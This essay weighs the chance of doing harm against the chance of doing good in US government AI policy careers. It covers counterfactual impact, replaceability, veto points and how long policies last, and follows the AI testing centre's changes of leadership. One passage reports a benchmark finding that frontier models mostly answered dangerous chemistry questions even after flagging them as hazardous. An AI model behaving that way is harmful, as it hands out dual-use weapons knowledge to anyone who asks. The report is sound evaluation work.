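# The risk of doing harm in government AI policy work, and how to weigh it against the chance of doing good

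## What government AI policy posts can do, and what counts as harm

Government AI policy consists of the laws, executive orders, technical standards, spending decisions and export controls (limits on selling technology abroad) that governments use to promote, steer and restrict artificial intelligence. In the United States, most of it comes from the White House, a handful of federal departments, Congress and the larger states. The people who make it, few of them well known, draft clauses, set thresholds, brief senators and design tests for AI models. Because American companies build much of the world's frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), a small change in Washington, whether helpful or mistaken, can have effects far outside the United States.

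### The posts

Political appointees have the most say over policy direction. The White House picks them, nearly all have ties to the president's party, and the president can remove them at any time. *The US AI policy landscape*, a 2025 guide from the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, estimates that there are roughly 4,000 across the executive branch, including about 225 in the offices around the president. They can redirect an agency or bring a subject to the president's attention, and an executive order can follow within days. In 2026 the administration began reorganising the government's AI testing centre without an act of Congress. That spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help run the centre. By October the administration was planning to move three of its senior staff to the White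 House to work under them, according to a report in The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

A person does not always need a current title to influence policy at this level. President Trump dropped a planned order on AI security hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May 2026, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. The order he signed on 2 June was a scaled-back version, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If the reports are right, one man's objection changed a national policy within hours, though outsiders cannot tell whether Trump would have signed the original draft without it.

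Career civil servants have less say in setting the direction of policy than in deciding what it means in practice. A president may order a restriction on chip exports, for example, but staff at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then specify which items it covers and where they may go. In its current career review, *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours says that implementation is in many cases a bigger bottleneck than finding good ideas. Civil servants also stay when administrations change, and elected officials, who have to be generalists, rely on them for advice about priorities as well as for execution. However, senior rank takes years to reach, and 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step.

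Only Congress can pass binding national laws, and it sets the budgets of the agencies that carry them out. Aides in a member's personal office cover many subjects, while committee staff specialise and work more closely on the text of bills. Since stand-alone bills rarely pass, a staffer's best chance is often to get a paragraph into a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. A single senator can stall a bill, so a Senate aide may find it easier to block a bill than to pass one. State legislatures move faster and have fewer staff, so one capable hire has more influence. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for limiting catastrophic risks and protects whistleblowers inside those companies. The risk of working at state level is that Congress can override the result.

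A technical evaluator may formally be a civil servant but has a different kind of power. Evaluators don't write rules. They measure what AI models can do, and their influence comes from how their findings shape what other officials believe. The main American evaluation body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 NIST was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Companies let it test their models before release under voluntary agreements, such as the one with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that NIST announced in May 2026, but it has no power to block a release.

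CAISI staff, for example, worked with the company Scale AI to develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models were right about half the time, and the best of them about two-thirds of the time. They mostly answered questions even after identifying them as potentially dangerous. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and that choice is also a form of power, because officials know more about the dangers that someone has decided to measure.

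Evaluators' findings help only the people who can read them. CAISI, which has $10 million a year and no permanent director, stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and Congress began to ask why in August 2026 (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Former officials said that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics will influence the findings, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money from the move.

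Britain and the European Union have the same four kinds of work, but power is distributed differently. Britain has far fewer political appointees, whom it calls special advisers, and a government with a majority in Parliament can usually pass its bills. The civil servants who prepare a bill in a London department therefore do much of what committee staff do in Washington. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with companies, as CAISI does, but has about eight times the budget. In the EU, only the European Commission can propose laws, so its officials write the first drafts. The Commission's AI Office also enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It has legal powers to demand information and evaluate models, which CAISI and the British institute lack. EU rules can change how companies behave well beyond Europe, as 80,000 Hours noted in 2023 about the EU's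 data protection law. The adviser still expected American posts to matter more on average, and saw work elsewhere as a complement to them.

### Harm, failure and bad luck

A person in one of these posts does harm when their action leaves the world worse than it would have been had they not acted, whether or not the world is better than it was before. The value of the world with the action, minus its value without the action, is the person's counterfactual impact, which is negative when they do harm.

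A policy can fail to help without doing harm. Congress passed major laws against the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022. 80,000 Hours uses the case to show that popular demand for action can lead to action that does not work. The laws dealt mainly with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase in deaths. On those facts the laws fell short, but they did harm only if deaths would have been lower without them, and the rising death toll alone does not show that.

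It is harder to tell whether a law does harm when chances to legislate are scarce. People who push a weak law make things worse if it displaces a stronger one that would otherwise have passed, even if the weak law does some good on its own. If nothing else would have passed, they help a little. A law with no direct effect can also do harm by wrongly convincing people that a risk is under control, because they then stop looking for better protection.

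A sound decision can also turn out badly. For example, a committee aide might back a rule that makes AI companies report accidents. On the best evidence available, the rule has a 90% chance of preventing damage worth 100 units and a 10% chance of causing damage worth 200, perhaps by overloading a small agency with paperwork just before an emergency. The expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, so backing the rule is reasonable. If the rule ends up causing damage, the aide has done harm by the definition above but still decided well. A reckless colleague may decide badly and still do good. Because bad luck is an easy excuse, the decision has to be judged by what the aide knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, at the time.

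Under this definition, stopping a harmful policy also counts as doing good. *Working in US AI policy* (80,000 Hours, 2019) reports that federal employees said they were seldom responsible for something remarkably good, and had more often stopped a policy that would have done unintended damage. Its interviewees included three senior officials, three federal science and technology staff and three congressional staffers. The evidence is thin, because 80,000 Hours could not check interviewees' accounts of their own influence, and anyone who has blocked a policy is likely to remember it as a bad one. If the pattern is real, it also implies that an official who blocks a good policy does harm that is as hard to see as the benefit of blocking a bad one.

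### Rival standards of harm

People in AI policy disagree about what makes the world worse. Some look first at catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to mass death or escapes human control. Others count lost innovation, such as the medicines, growth and national advantage that a rule delays or prevents. Others ask how a policy affects civil liberties and the concentration of power, including who gains authority, over whom, and who can check it.

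Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, would be judged differently under each. It sets up a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, decides which models cross the threshold. Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out any licensing or preclearance requirement, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

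For someone worried about catastrophe, 30 days of access is better than none, since specialists can look for dangerous abilities and defenders can repair weak systems. But a developer can decline, and a benchmark of hacking skill doesn't measure biological weapons risk. The scheme could even do more harm than good if it leads Congress to believe the problem is under control.

Someone who counts lost innovation as harm would have the opposite concern about the order. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with the White House's statement that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Trump gave a similar reason for the abandoned signing in May, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead, in remarks binarybreakaway quoted in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned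 Signing* (2026). On this view, a month's wait is a harm whether or not the law requires it, and a voluntary scheme may become compulsory.

A separate complaint is about the power of the NSA's director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. There are also no published criteria for who becomes a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists raises these points in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) as problems of credibility and accuracy, and wants to keep the order's aims. A civil libertarian would go further and ask why an intelligence agency should get early access to unusually capable hacking tools. Secrecy adds to the worry. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the administration finished its testing framework in August 2026 and had still not released it in September.

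A remedy for one group's concern can also make another's worse. Making the scheme compulsory would reassure the first group, alarm the second and, with the NSA still in charge, alarm the third even more. Publishing the thresholds would let outsiders check the agency's work, but might also show an attacker which models to seek out. The Federation proposes putting an independent assessor between the developers and the agencies, which it concedes would add time and expense but thinks manageable. Some of this disagreement is factual, and better evidence about the order's effects would narrow it. The rest is about how much a month of delay or a new power for the NSA should weigh against a small cut in the risk of disaster, so whatever the evidence shows, some people will think an official who strengthens the order has done harm.

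### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours recommends government AI policy work, and says in its current review that this may be the best way for people who suit it to have a social impact. It also warns that the risk of doing harm by accident is higher than in most other governance paths. It supports this comparison with three reasons but no data. First, the government is powerful, so small policies have large effects. Second, most colleagues will not put AI safety first, which makes it hard to keep one's own work focused on it. Third, government is slow to change course, so a harmful policy is much harder to undo than a misguided think-tank report. These reasons are plausible, and the third is the strongest because it applies even to an official who notices the mistake early.

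The review names three ways to do harm. One is politicisation: tying AI safety to one ideological camp, so that opponents find it easier to dismiss. Another is false reassurance. The last is suppressing technology that would have been extremely beneficial. Its guidance is equally short:

- ideally, rule out courses of action that might have a big negative impact;
- develop expertise, get training, build a network and draw on the field's accumulated wisdom;
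- match your capabilities to your project and your influence.

In 2023 both lists had seven entries. The list of harms already included false reassurance and the suppression of useful technology. It did not include politicisation, though a separate passage on advocacy warned about polarising the public. Five of the 2023 harms are no longer listed: crowding out a better policy, raising tension between countries, passing a policy that has the opposite of its intended effect, setting a precedent that dangerous actors could exploit, and funding projects that prove dangerous. The guidance also no longer includes its warnings against naive optimising and hard-to-reverse actions, or its appeals to humility and cooperative norms.

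Scope may partly explain the omissions. The 2023 advice covered all of AI governance, including research, company jobs and advocacy, where a warning about funding makes more sense. But backfiring policies and bad precedents are clearly risks of government work, and 80,000 Hours gives no sign of thinking they have become less likely. The missing advice about irreversible actions is even odder, since the current review stresses how hard it is to reverse policy. Someone in a government post would benefit from reading both versions.

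80,000 Hours has also changed its view of where to work. In its article on US policy, as revised in July 2023, it still preferred a policy job at a leading AI company to a similarly senior one in Washington. In 2024 it put AI governance and policy at the top of its list of careers, above technical safety research. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* explains that this was partly because governments seemed more willing to act. Its view of the Defense Department remains unsettled. The 2025 guide lists the department among the especially promising places to work, while the current review says that work there has significant potential for harm and that 80,000 Hours has recommended few of its jobs.

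All this advice starts from a concern with catastrophic risks from AI. 80,000 Hours ranks careers largely by what they might do about those risks, and in 2024 it named Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds work on them, as its largest funder. Its list of harms has one entry on lost innovation and none on civil liberties, although its 2024 update counted AI-assisted totalitarianism among the possible catastrophes. Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a site run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, instead profiles institutions and explains how to get into them, and it covers biosecurity and cybersecurity as well as AI. The training organisation BlueDot Impact now sends readers of its own *US AI policy careers* page to that site. Someone who thinks over-regulation is the greater danger could take the same post in the Commerce Department to keep rules few and light, and would count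 as a success much of what 80,000 Hours would call a missed opportunity.

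## Estimating how much difference one official makes

Someone considering a government post can estimate the value of applying from the chance of getting the post, the chance of affecting a decision while in it, the size of that effect, and what the runner-up would have done instead. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of an offer and, once in the post, a 10% chance of changing a decision in a way worth 500 units. Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 0.1 × 500 = 10. But if the runner-up would have had an 8% chance of making the same change, the applicant adds only two percentage points, and the estimate falls to 0.2 × 0.02 × 500 = 2. If the runner-up would have had a 12% chance, the estimate is −2, which means applying does more harm than good in expectation.

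The chance of getting a post depends heavily on elections. 80,000 Hours warns that, for many roles, earlier ties to one party, including donations, effectively confine a person to that party. If an applicant would have a 20% chance under a friendly administration and none under a hostile one, and thinks the next election is a toss-up, they should start from 10%. In estimating how much difference they would make, applicants should also subtract the good they would have done in another job.

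The chance of affecting a decision is harder to quantify. *The US AI policy landscape* says that 80,000 Hours cannot predict precisely when and where the key decisions on AI will happen, so an applicant has to average over many possible decisions, most of which they will never work on. The adviser thinks junior staff can still matter a good deal, because decision makers often defer to experts. But one person rarely creates a policy alone, so credit is hard to assign. If a law needed a particular drafter, a committee chair and a senator, and would have failed if any one of them had been missing, each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole law. That is the right figure for each of them to use when deciding what to do, but a funder who adds the three together counts the law three times.

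Estimates for whole careers vary widely. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, an essay for people who choose careers by their social impact, says that those with the right strengths have a decent to high chance of several "big wins" over a career. Few such people had gone into US policy, but the essay reports that after only a few years a large portion of them could make a compelling case that they had achieved a huge success, such as the equivalent of moving billions of dollars to a cause they favoured. The essay says it has no exact numbers. It relies on people's accounts of their own successes, and nobody seems to have asked them what they made worse. 80,000 Hours was more cautious in 2019, calling US AI policy a high-risk, high-reward option with a significant chance of little social impact.

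### What a replacement would have done

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill imagined a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, a slightly less efficient person would take it and save nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week. She is highly replaceable, meaning that another person in the same post would have done most of the same things.

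Comparing an official only with the runner-up is too simple, as Todd argued in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), because the runner-up takes another job, which displaces someone else, and so on. If the runner-up for a Commerce Department post cares about the same problems, they may do useful work in a Senate office instead, and the person who got the post can count some of that work towards their own impact.

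80,000 Hours used to overstate replaceability, sometimes suggesting that a worker's direct impact is typically close to zero after subtracting what their replacement would have achieved. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is partly an apology for this, and calls the amount to subtract highly uncertain. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary, and the best candidate may be much better than the next. The article suggests asking the employer what they would do if they could not hire you.

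How much difference one official makes depends on the post. Some posts, such as CAISI's permanent director, go unfilled. When a post has plenty of candidates, the minister or senator hiring will usually pick someone who shares their aims, so any successful candidate would do much the same on the questions the boss cares about. Differences are more likely in the details the boss leaves to staff, such as how a bill defines a "developer". An official who disagrees with the administration may do the job worse than a replacement who agrees with it.

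Small differences in skill can also have large effects. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* compares a fundraiser who raises $1 million where another would have raised $800,000 with one who persuades a donor to give $1 million where a slightly weaker fundraiser would have got nothing. Much policy work resembles the second case, because a briefing either persuades a senator to back an amendment or it doesn't. Small mistakes can have large effects for the same reason, so one careless definition could stop a rule from working.

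Applicants have a motive to think they would do better than whoever they would replace. 80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* encourages this by telling readers they have a good chance of being a better elected official than the person they would replace. It argues that its readers want to solve pressing problems and probably know more about catastrophic risks from AI. It also points out that fewer than 10% of House members in recent years had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Rare knowledge is an advantage, but good intentions are much weaker evidence because most candidates would say they have them. Neither shows that a person can negotiate or will notice when a clause could backfire.

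Whether replaceability excuses harm is also morally disputed. MacAskill argued that an engineer at a petrochemical company makes nobody worse off if the replacement would have caused just as much pollution. By that reasoning, and by the counterfactual definition of harm, an official who drafts a harmful surveillance rule exactly as the next person would have drafted it has done no harm. 80,000 Hours, in its 2015 correction, replied that most moral theories that look beyond consequences disagree. On those theories, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. It added that harmful work can damage a person's character and reputation and encourage others to do the same. If the replacement would have done only half the damage, the official is responsible for the other half on any view.

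### Evidence on individual officials

The most detailed measurements of what individual officials contribute come from public procurement, which is very different from AI policy. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, studied 16 million purchases of standard goods by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. Buyers of such goods are supposed to pay the lowest price the rules allow, so their performance is easy to compare. The economists used the wording of contracts to sort purchases into narrow product categories. They could then separate an official's effect on prices from an organisation's, because many officials buy for several organisations and many organisations use several officials. If a hospital pays less when a certain official does the buying, and so do the official's other clients, the official is probably the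 reason. Prices fell sharply when organisations switched to more effective buyers, and rose when they switched to less effective ones.

By the paper's headline measure, officials and organisations together account for 39% of the variation in prices. Its preferred separate estimates are 21% for officials and 26% for organisations. These percentages are easy to misread because they are ratios of standard deviations, whereas "variation explained" more commonly refers to variances, which are the squares of standard deviations. Officials' effects have a standard deviation of 0.263, which is 21% of the 1.280 for logged prices after adjusting for the product and the month. As shares of variance, officials explain about 4%, organisations about 7%, and the two together about 15%. The combined share is more than the sum because better officials tend to work with better organisations.

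A small share of the variance can still be worth a lot of money. Best and colleagues calculate that raising the worst quarter of officials to the 75th percentile would save 4.6% of the $86 billion in annual procurement spending.

They also found that the effect of a policy depended on who carried it out. For part of each year, Russia favoured domestic manufacturers by paying winning bidders who offered foreign goods only 85% of their bid. This cut prices by 12% when the least effective quarter of officials ran the purchases and by 0.7% when the most effective quarter did, and prices rose for some of the best officials. The effect of a rule requiring audits of AI models could likewise depend on whether the agency has experienced evaluators, so nobody can judge the size of that effect from the rule's text alone.

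The general finding that people in the same job, under the same rules, can get very different results applies to AI policy, but the study's percentages do not. Russian buyers had one clear aim and a result that anyone could check within weeks, and many made dozens of purchases, enough for differences in skill to show. An AI policy official has several competing aims, shares each decision with many colleagues, and may take part in only two or three important ones. The study also compares officials with one another, whereas an applicant needs a comparison with the runner-up, and those two are probably closer in ability than two officials picked at random.

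Even that does not hold everywhere. Janke, Propper and Sadun (2018), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, followed chief executives who moved between hospitals in the English National Health Service, and checked the results by comparing matched hospitals. They found little evidence that individual chief executives affected a large set of performance measures, and this was not because the best managers went to poor hospitals. Chief executives' pay still differed, which suggested to Janke and colleagues that employers thought some were better than others. A chief executive has far more authority than a purchasing officer but has to work through thousands of other people. An AI policy official at the head of a large agency may be in a similar position, so seniority is a poor guide to influence.

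An official makes more difference when the alternative is someone with opposing views. *Long-term consequences of election results*, a study that used close races to isolate the effect of who won, found that election results changed roll-call voting for more than a decade in the US House and more than two decades in the Senate. Incumbents did not seem to adapt their votes over time, and voters did not seem to punish them for it. The same could be true of a political appointee whose likely replacement holds opposite views on AI regulation. However, changing votes does not necessarily change laws, and appointees seldom stay in office for two decades.

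### When a more effective official does harm

An official can affect both whether a rule passes and how good it is. Suppose a rule is worth +100 if well designed and −150 if badly designed. If the replacement holds the job, the rule has a 0.3 chance of passing and, if it passes, a 0.7 chance of being well designed. A passed rule is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25 on average, so the expected value is 0.3 × 25 = 7.5. The table compares the replacement with two officials who are both better at getting rules passed.

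| Person in post | Chance of passing | Chance of good design | Average value if passed | Expected value | Difference from replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 0.3 | 0.7 | 25 | 7.5 | n/a |
| Better at passing and at design | 0.4 | 0.8 | 50 | 20 | +12.5 |
| Better at passing, worse at design | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | −7.5 |

The official in the last row looks more effective than the replacement because the rule passes more often. But the official does harm, entirely because the rule's design is weaker. At a 0.6 chance of good design, a passed rule is worth nothing on average, so how often it passes makes no difference. Below 0.6, skill at passing rules makes the expected outcome worse. With a 0.5 chance of good design, for example, raising the chance of passage from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the expected value from −7.5 to −10.

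For the official in the middle row, design matters more than passage. Raising only the chance of passing, from 0.3 to 0.4, would increase the expected value from 7.5 to 10. Raising only the chance of good design, from 0.7 to 0.8, would increase it to 15. Doing both would increase it to 20, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined.

Officials often have to accept a worse clause to win a vote, which lowers the chance of good design but raises the chance of passing. In this example, an official who raises the chance of passing by ten percentage points, to 0.4, can let the chance of good design fall by at most two and a half points, to 0.675, without reducing the expected value. That limit depends on the made-up values of +100 and −150, and the official could give up more if a bad rule did less harm. But officials who measure their success by the bills they help to pass will not notice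 when they have given up too much.

### Actors who can block

A bill's chance of passing depends on how many people can block it. An American bill needs approval from both chambers of Congress and usually the president. A committee chair can decline to schedule it, and in the Senate 41 members can usually prevent a vote. Courts can strike it down after it passes.

Suppose a proposal needs the consent of five actors, and each consents with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The proposal passes with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, even though each actor is likely to support it. An official who secures one actor's consent raises that probability to 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. This gain is roughly the size of the improvement in the table, so the better officials in the table need to be able to secure the consent of a committee chair or a department. An official who turns one actor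 against the proposal lowers its probability of passing from 0.33 to zero, which in this example is four times as large a change. This fits with federal employees' reports that their best work was often stopping a bad policy.

If the five actors are equally likely to reject good and bad proposals, they stop both at the same rate. But if their judgement is slightly better, and each consents to a good proposal with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.7, good proposals pass about twice as often as bad ones (about 33% versus 17%). This is the best argument for having many actors who can block a proposal. The argument fails when they object for reasons unrelated to quality, such as which party wrote the bill, or when they all make the same mistake.

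People who can block a proposal seldom need to, because they can ask for an exemption, a smaller budget or a later start date in return for their consent. After several such bargains, even a proposal that passes has less effect than its sponsors intended. This limits the damage from a bad proposal, but it may also remove the part that made a good one work. For instance, Congress might still require companies to report accidents but remove the money for staff to read the reports.

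Once a law is in force, the same actors make it hard to repeal, because repeal needs a new law and therefore the same consents. The obstacles that make a mistake less likely to become law therefore also make it last longer if it does. By the time anyone attempts a repeal, an agency has staff to run the old law and companies have spent money complying with it. Even if each of the five would agree to repeal a bad law with a probability of 0.8, an attempt succeeds only a third of the time, and someone must first decide that it is worth trying. This is one cause of lock-in, the tendency of a decision to stay in force after the reasons for it have gone. It also gives some support to 80,000 Hours' warning that harmful policies are hard to reverse.

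### How long policies last

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, then at Stanford University, measured this persistence. According to the abstract in *Persistence in policy* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he traced more than 800 US state policies that had been put to close referendums since 1900. He used a regression discontinuity design, looking at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. Whether a measure gets 49.5% or 50.5% is largely luck, so measures that narrowly pass and narrowly fail should be alike in other respects, and any later gap between them is probably due to the result itself.

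Passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. Just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force a century later. Just under 40% of those that narrowly failed were also in force by then, because they had passed at a later date. Zach Freitas-Groff found the same pattern in congressional legislation and in referendums abroad, according to Stanford IRISS's summary of his dissertation, titled *Zach Freitas-Groff*.

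Many of the policies that narrowly lost were eventually adopted, so the impact of winning is only the gap between the shares of winning and losing policies in force. A gap of 40 percentage points that lasts a century still adds up to an average of about 40 extra years in force. People who estimate the value of policy campaigns have typically assumed about five years. Most narrowly rejected measures were still not law a hundred years later, so an official who blocks a good policy may block it for a very long time.

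Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist because people stop thinking about the subject after a vote. He found no evidence that they had changed their minds about it. If he is right, AI policy should be less durable than most, because public attention to AI is growing. He did find that policies persisted somewhat less when interest in them could be expected to grow. Bargaining also reduces the gap between proposals that passed and those that failed. Voters can only accept or reject a referendum, but members of Congress can revive a failed bill in a weaker form, and in the cases he examined they often did.

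Some recent federal policies have been reversed quickly. Congress passed large clean energy incentives in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, and a 2025 law phased out many of them after a change of administration. Saltzberg (2026) recounts this case in arguing that the habits that once preserved major commitments have eroded. One prominent case does not overturn an average over hundreds of policies, but it resembles a high-profile, partisan AI law more closely than an obscure state ballot measure does.

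Much American AI policy consists of executive orders, which a new president can revoke alone. President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI on the day he returned to office in January 2025, though the testing institute that had grown out of it survived under a new name. *Persistent unilateral action* offers an explanation of why some executive action survives a hostile successor. Presidents tend to act alone when the groups that want a policy are too weak to get it through Congress, and that weakness also makes the policy easy to rescind. But if the action strengthens those groups, a successor may leave it in place, as the first Trump administration did with the Obama Justice Department's lenient approach to cannabis. An AI testing programme, good or bad, could last in the same way if companies came to rely on it.

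A rule can also stay in force after it stops being useful. Suppose a law applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, the law no longer covers the models it was meant for, but companies above the threshold still pay to comply. Keeping the law in force then prolongs its costs more than its benefits. If this doubled the damage from the badly designed rule in the table, from −150 to −300, the replacement's expected value would fall from 7.5 to −6, and a passed rule would need a 0.75 chance of being well designed to break even. A sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it, would limit that loss.

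## Working under political limits, and deciding when to object or leave

A minister, a secretary or a member of Congress usually sets the aims that government staff work towards. Staff can argue against a decision, then either carry it out or leave. Someone who joined a government to make AI safer can therefore do harm by working competently towards a goal they would never have chosen.

### How political limits lead to harm

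Suppose a new commerce secretary tells an official to rewrite a reporting rule so that it covers fewer AI companies. The official thinks the old rule was about right. If they draft the new rule carefully, it may survive a court challenge that would have defeated a clumsier version, so their skill could make the outcome worse.

Superiors can also change an official's advice before releasing it. In 2002 and 2003 Philip Cooney, a former oil industry lobbyist working at the White House, edited federal climate reports to make the science look less certain. The reports still carried the authority of the government's research programme, so readers had good reason to think the wording was the scientists' own. An AI evaluator's work could mislead Congress in the same way if a summary left out the finding that a model helped with a dangerous task, especially if the evaluator had a good reputation.

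A respected official can lend credibility to a weak policy even if nobody changes what the official wrote. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order on AI security Trump abandoned in May 2026, after companies complained of overregulation, would have asked for 90 days of access to models. The version he signed asks for 30. A safety specialist who had worked on the longer period would have had to decide whether to help launch the shorter one. Thirty days of access may well be worth having, but legislators who see the specialist at the launch may wrongly conclude that the problem is under control.

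An election can undo the work. Usually that only wastes the effort, but it does harm if companies or other agencies have dropped their own precautions because they were relying on the programme.

The hardest change for officials to notice is in their own opinions. Rufus Miles, an American budget official, told the story of a budget examiner who had sharply criticized one agency, took a better-paid job there and was soon defending what he used to attack. Miles drew the rule that where people stand depends on where they sit. But the examiner may also have learned something, since people inside an agency know about constraints that outsiders miss. Some changes of mind that look like capture happen for this reason. Officials can check by trying to name the fact or argument that changed their mind. If they can point only to colleagues' confidence, or to how tiresome the old view had become in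 meetings, they were probably responding to social pressure within the institution.

### The AI testing centre under two presidents

Most of these pressures have affected CAISI. The Commerce Department created it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set out a wider programme, including reports to the government on models trained above a compute threshold. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed much of the policy around the institute.

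In June 2025 the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though he also wanted the centre to keep AI systems secure, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the renaming as more than cosmetic. Staff who had joined to measure dangers went on testing models, but they now worked for a secretary who saw safety standards largely as an obstacle.

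In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. The administration pushed him out after four days, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Anthropic was then in an open dispute with the government. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a supply chain risk. According to MeriTalk, the *Washington Post* reported that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department did not confirm this. One of its officials told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining.

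If the *Post* is right, Burns lost the job for something he had done before taking it, and being more tactful in the role would not have saved him. An applicant from an AI company should include that risk when estimating the chance of ever influencing a decision. The risk is also hard to predict, because the government did not treat Anthropic consistently. While the Pentagon was shunning the company, the National Security Agency was reportedly using its Mythos Preview model.

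The department replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Within weeks, administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the new executive order into effect. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the June instruction, as summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Officials had a reasonable motive for caution, as they were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But some officials also thought the order had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing.

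Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported a large role for the NSA and argued that it could work alongside CAISI. He also stressed that CAISI had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, an argument likely to appeal to an administration preoccupied with competition from China.

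Fall resigned on 20 July, after three months. Nobody gave a reason (Collins, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, 2026), but a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but in November Raman was still doing both jobs, ABC News reported.

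By then it was unclear how much of the centre Raman controlled, because Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Cairncross and Kratsios, to help run it. According to Reuters, a White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for moving senior staff closer to the president's team. The centre also changed its name again, to CAISSI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

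CAISI's technical work was more stable than its leadership. The centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026, about a week after the news that Fall would replace Burns. It signed new testing agreements with companies that month. In October Scale AI published the DualChem chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre, as FedScoop reported. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, called in June for the government to strengthen the centre. An evaluator who stayed could still produce findings that officials used. But the public could no longer see most of these findings, so it could not tell whether anyone had acted on them.

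### What disagreement does to performance

Officials who disagree with the president may also do their jobs less well. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu measured this in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023). They matched the personnel records of US federal employees from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify Democrats and Republicans. Political appointees were replaced when the president's party changed, but career staff mostly stayed, so at any time many of them were working for a president from the other party.

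The economists then looked at procurement officers, whose contracts leave a record of costs. They compared the same officer under presidents of different parties, so a careless officer could not distort the result. When officers were politically misaligned with the president, their contracts went further over budget, by about 8% of the average overrun. If the average overrun were $1 million, misalignment would add about $80,000. Their contracts also ran later. The evidence suggested that morale was lower, and that officers who did not share the government's aims seemed to put less into the work.

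Buying goods and services is very different from AI policy work, and party registration is a crude measure of whether someone agrees with a particular programme. A Democrat who thinks a Republican administration has the right approach to AI testing may be well motivated. But the officers in the study mostly did work that had little to do with party politics, and their performance still suffered. An AI official who disagrees with the purpose of the work might lose more motivation. Anyone planning to stay in a hostile administration to keep standards up should allow for the chance that their own will slip.

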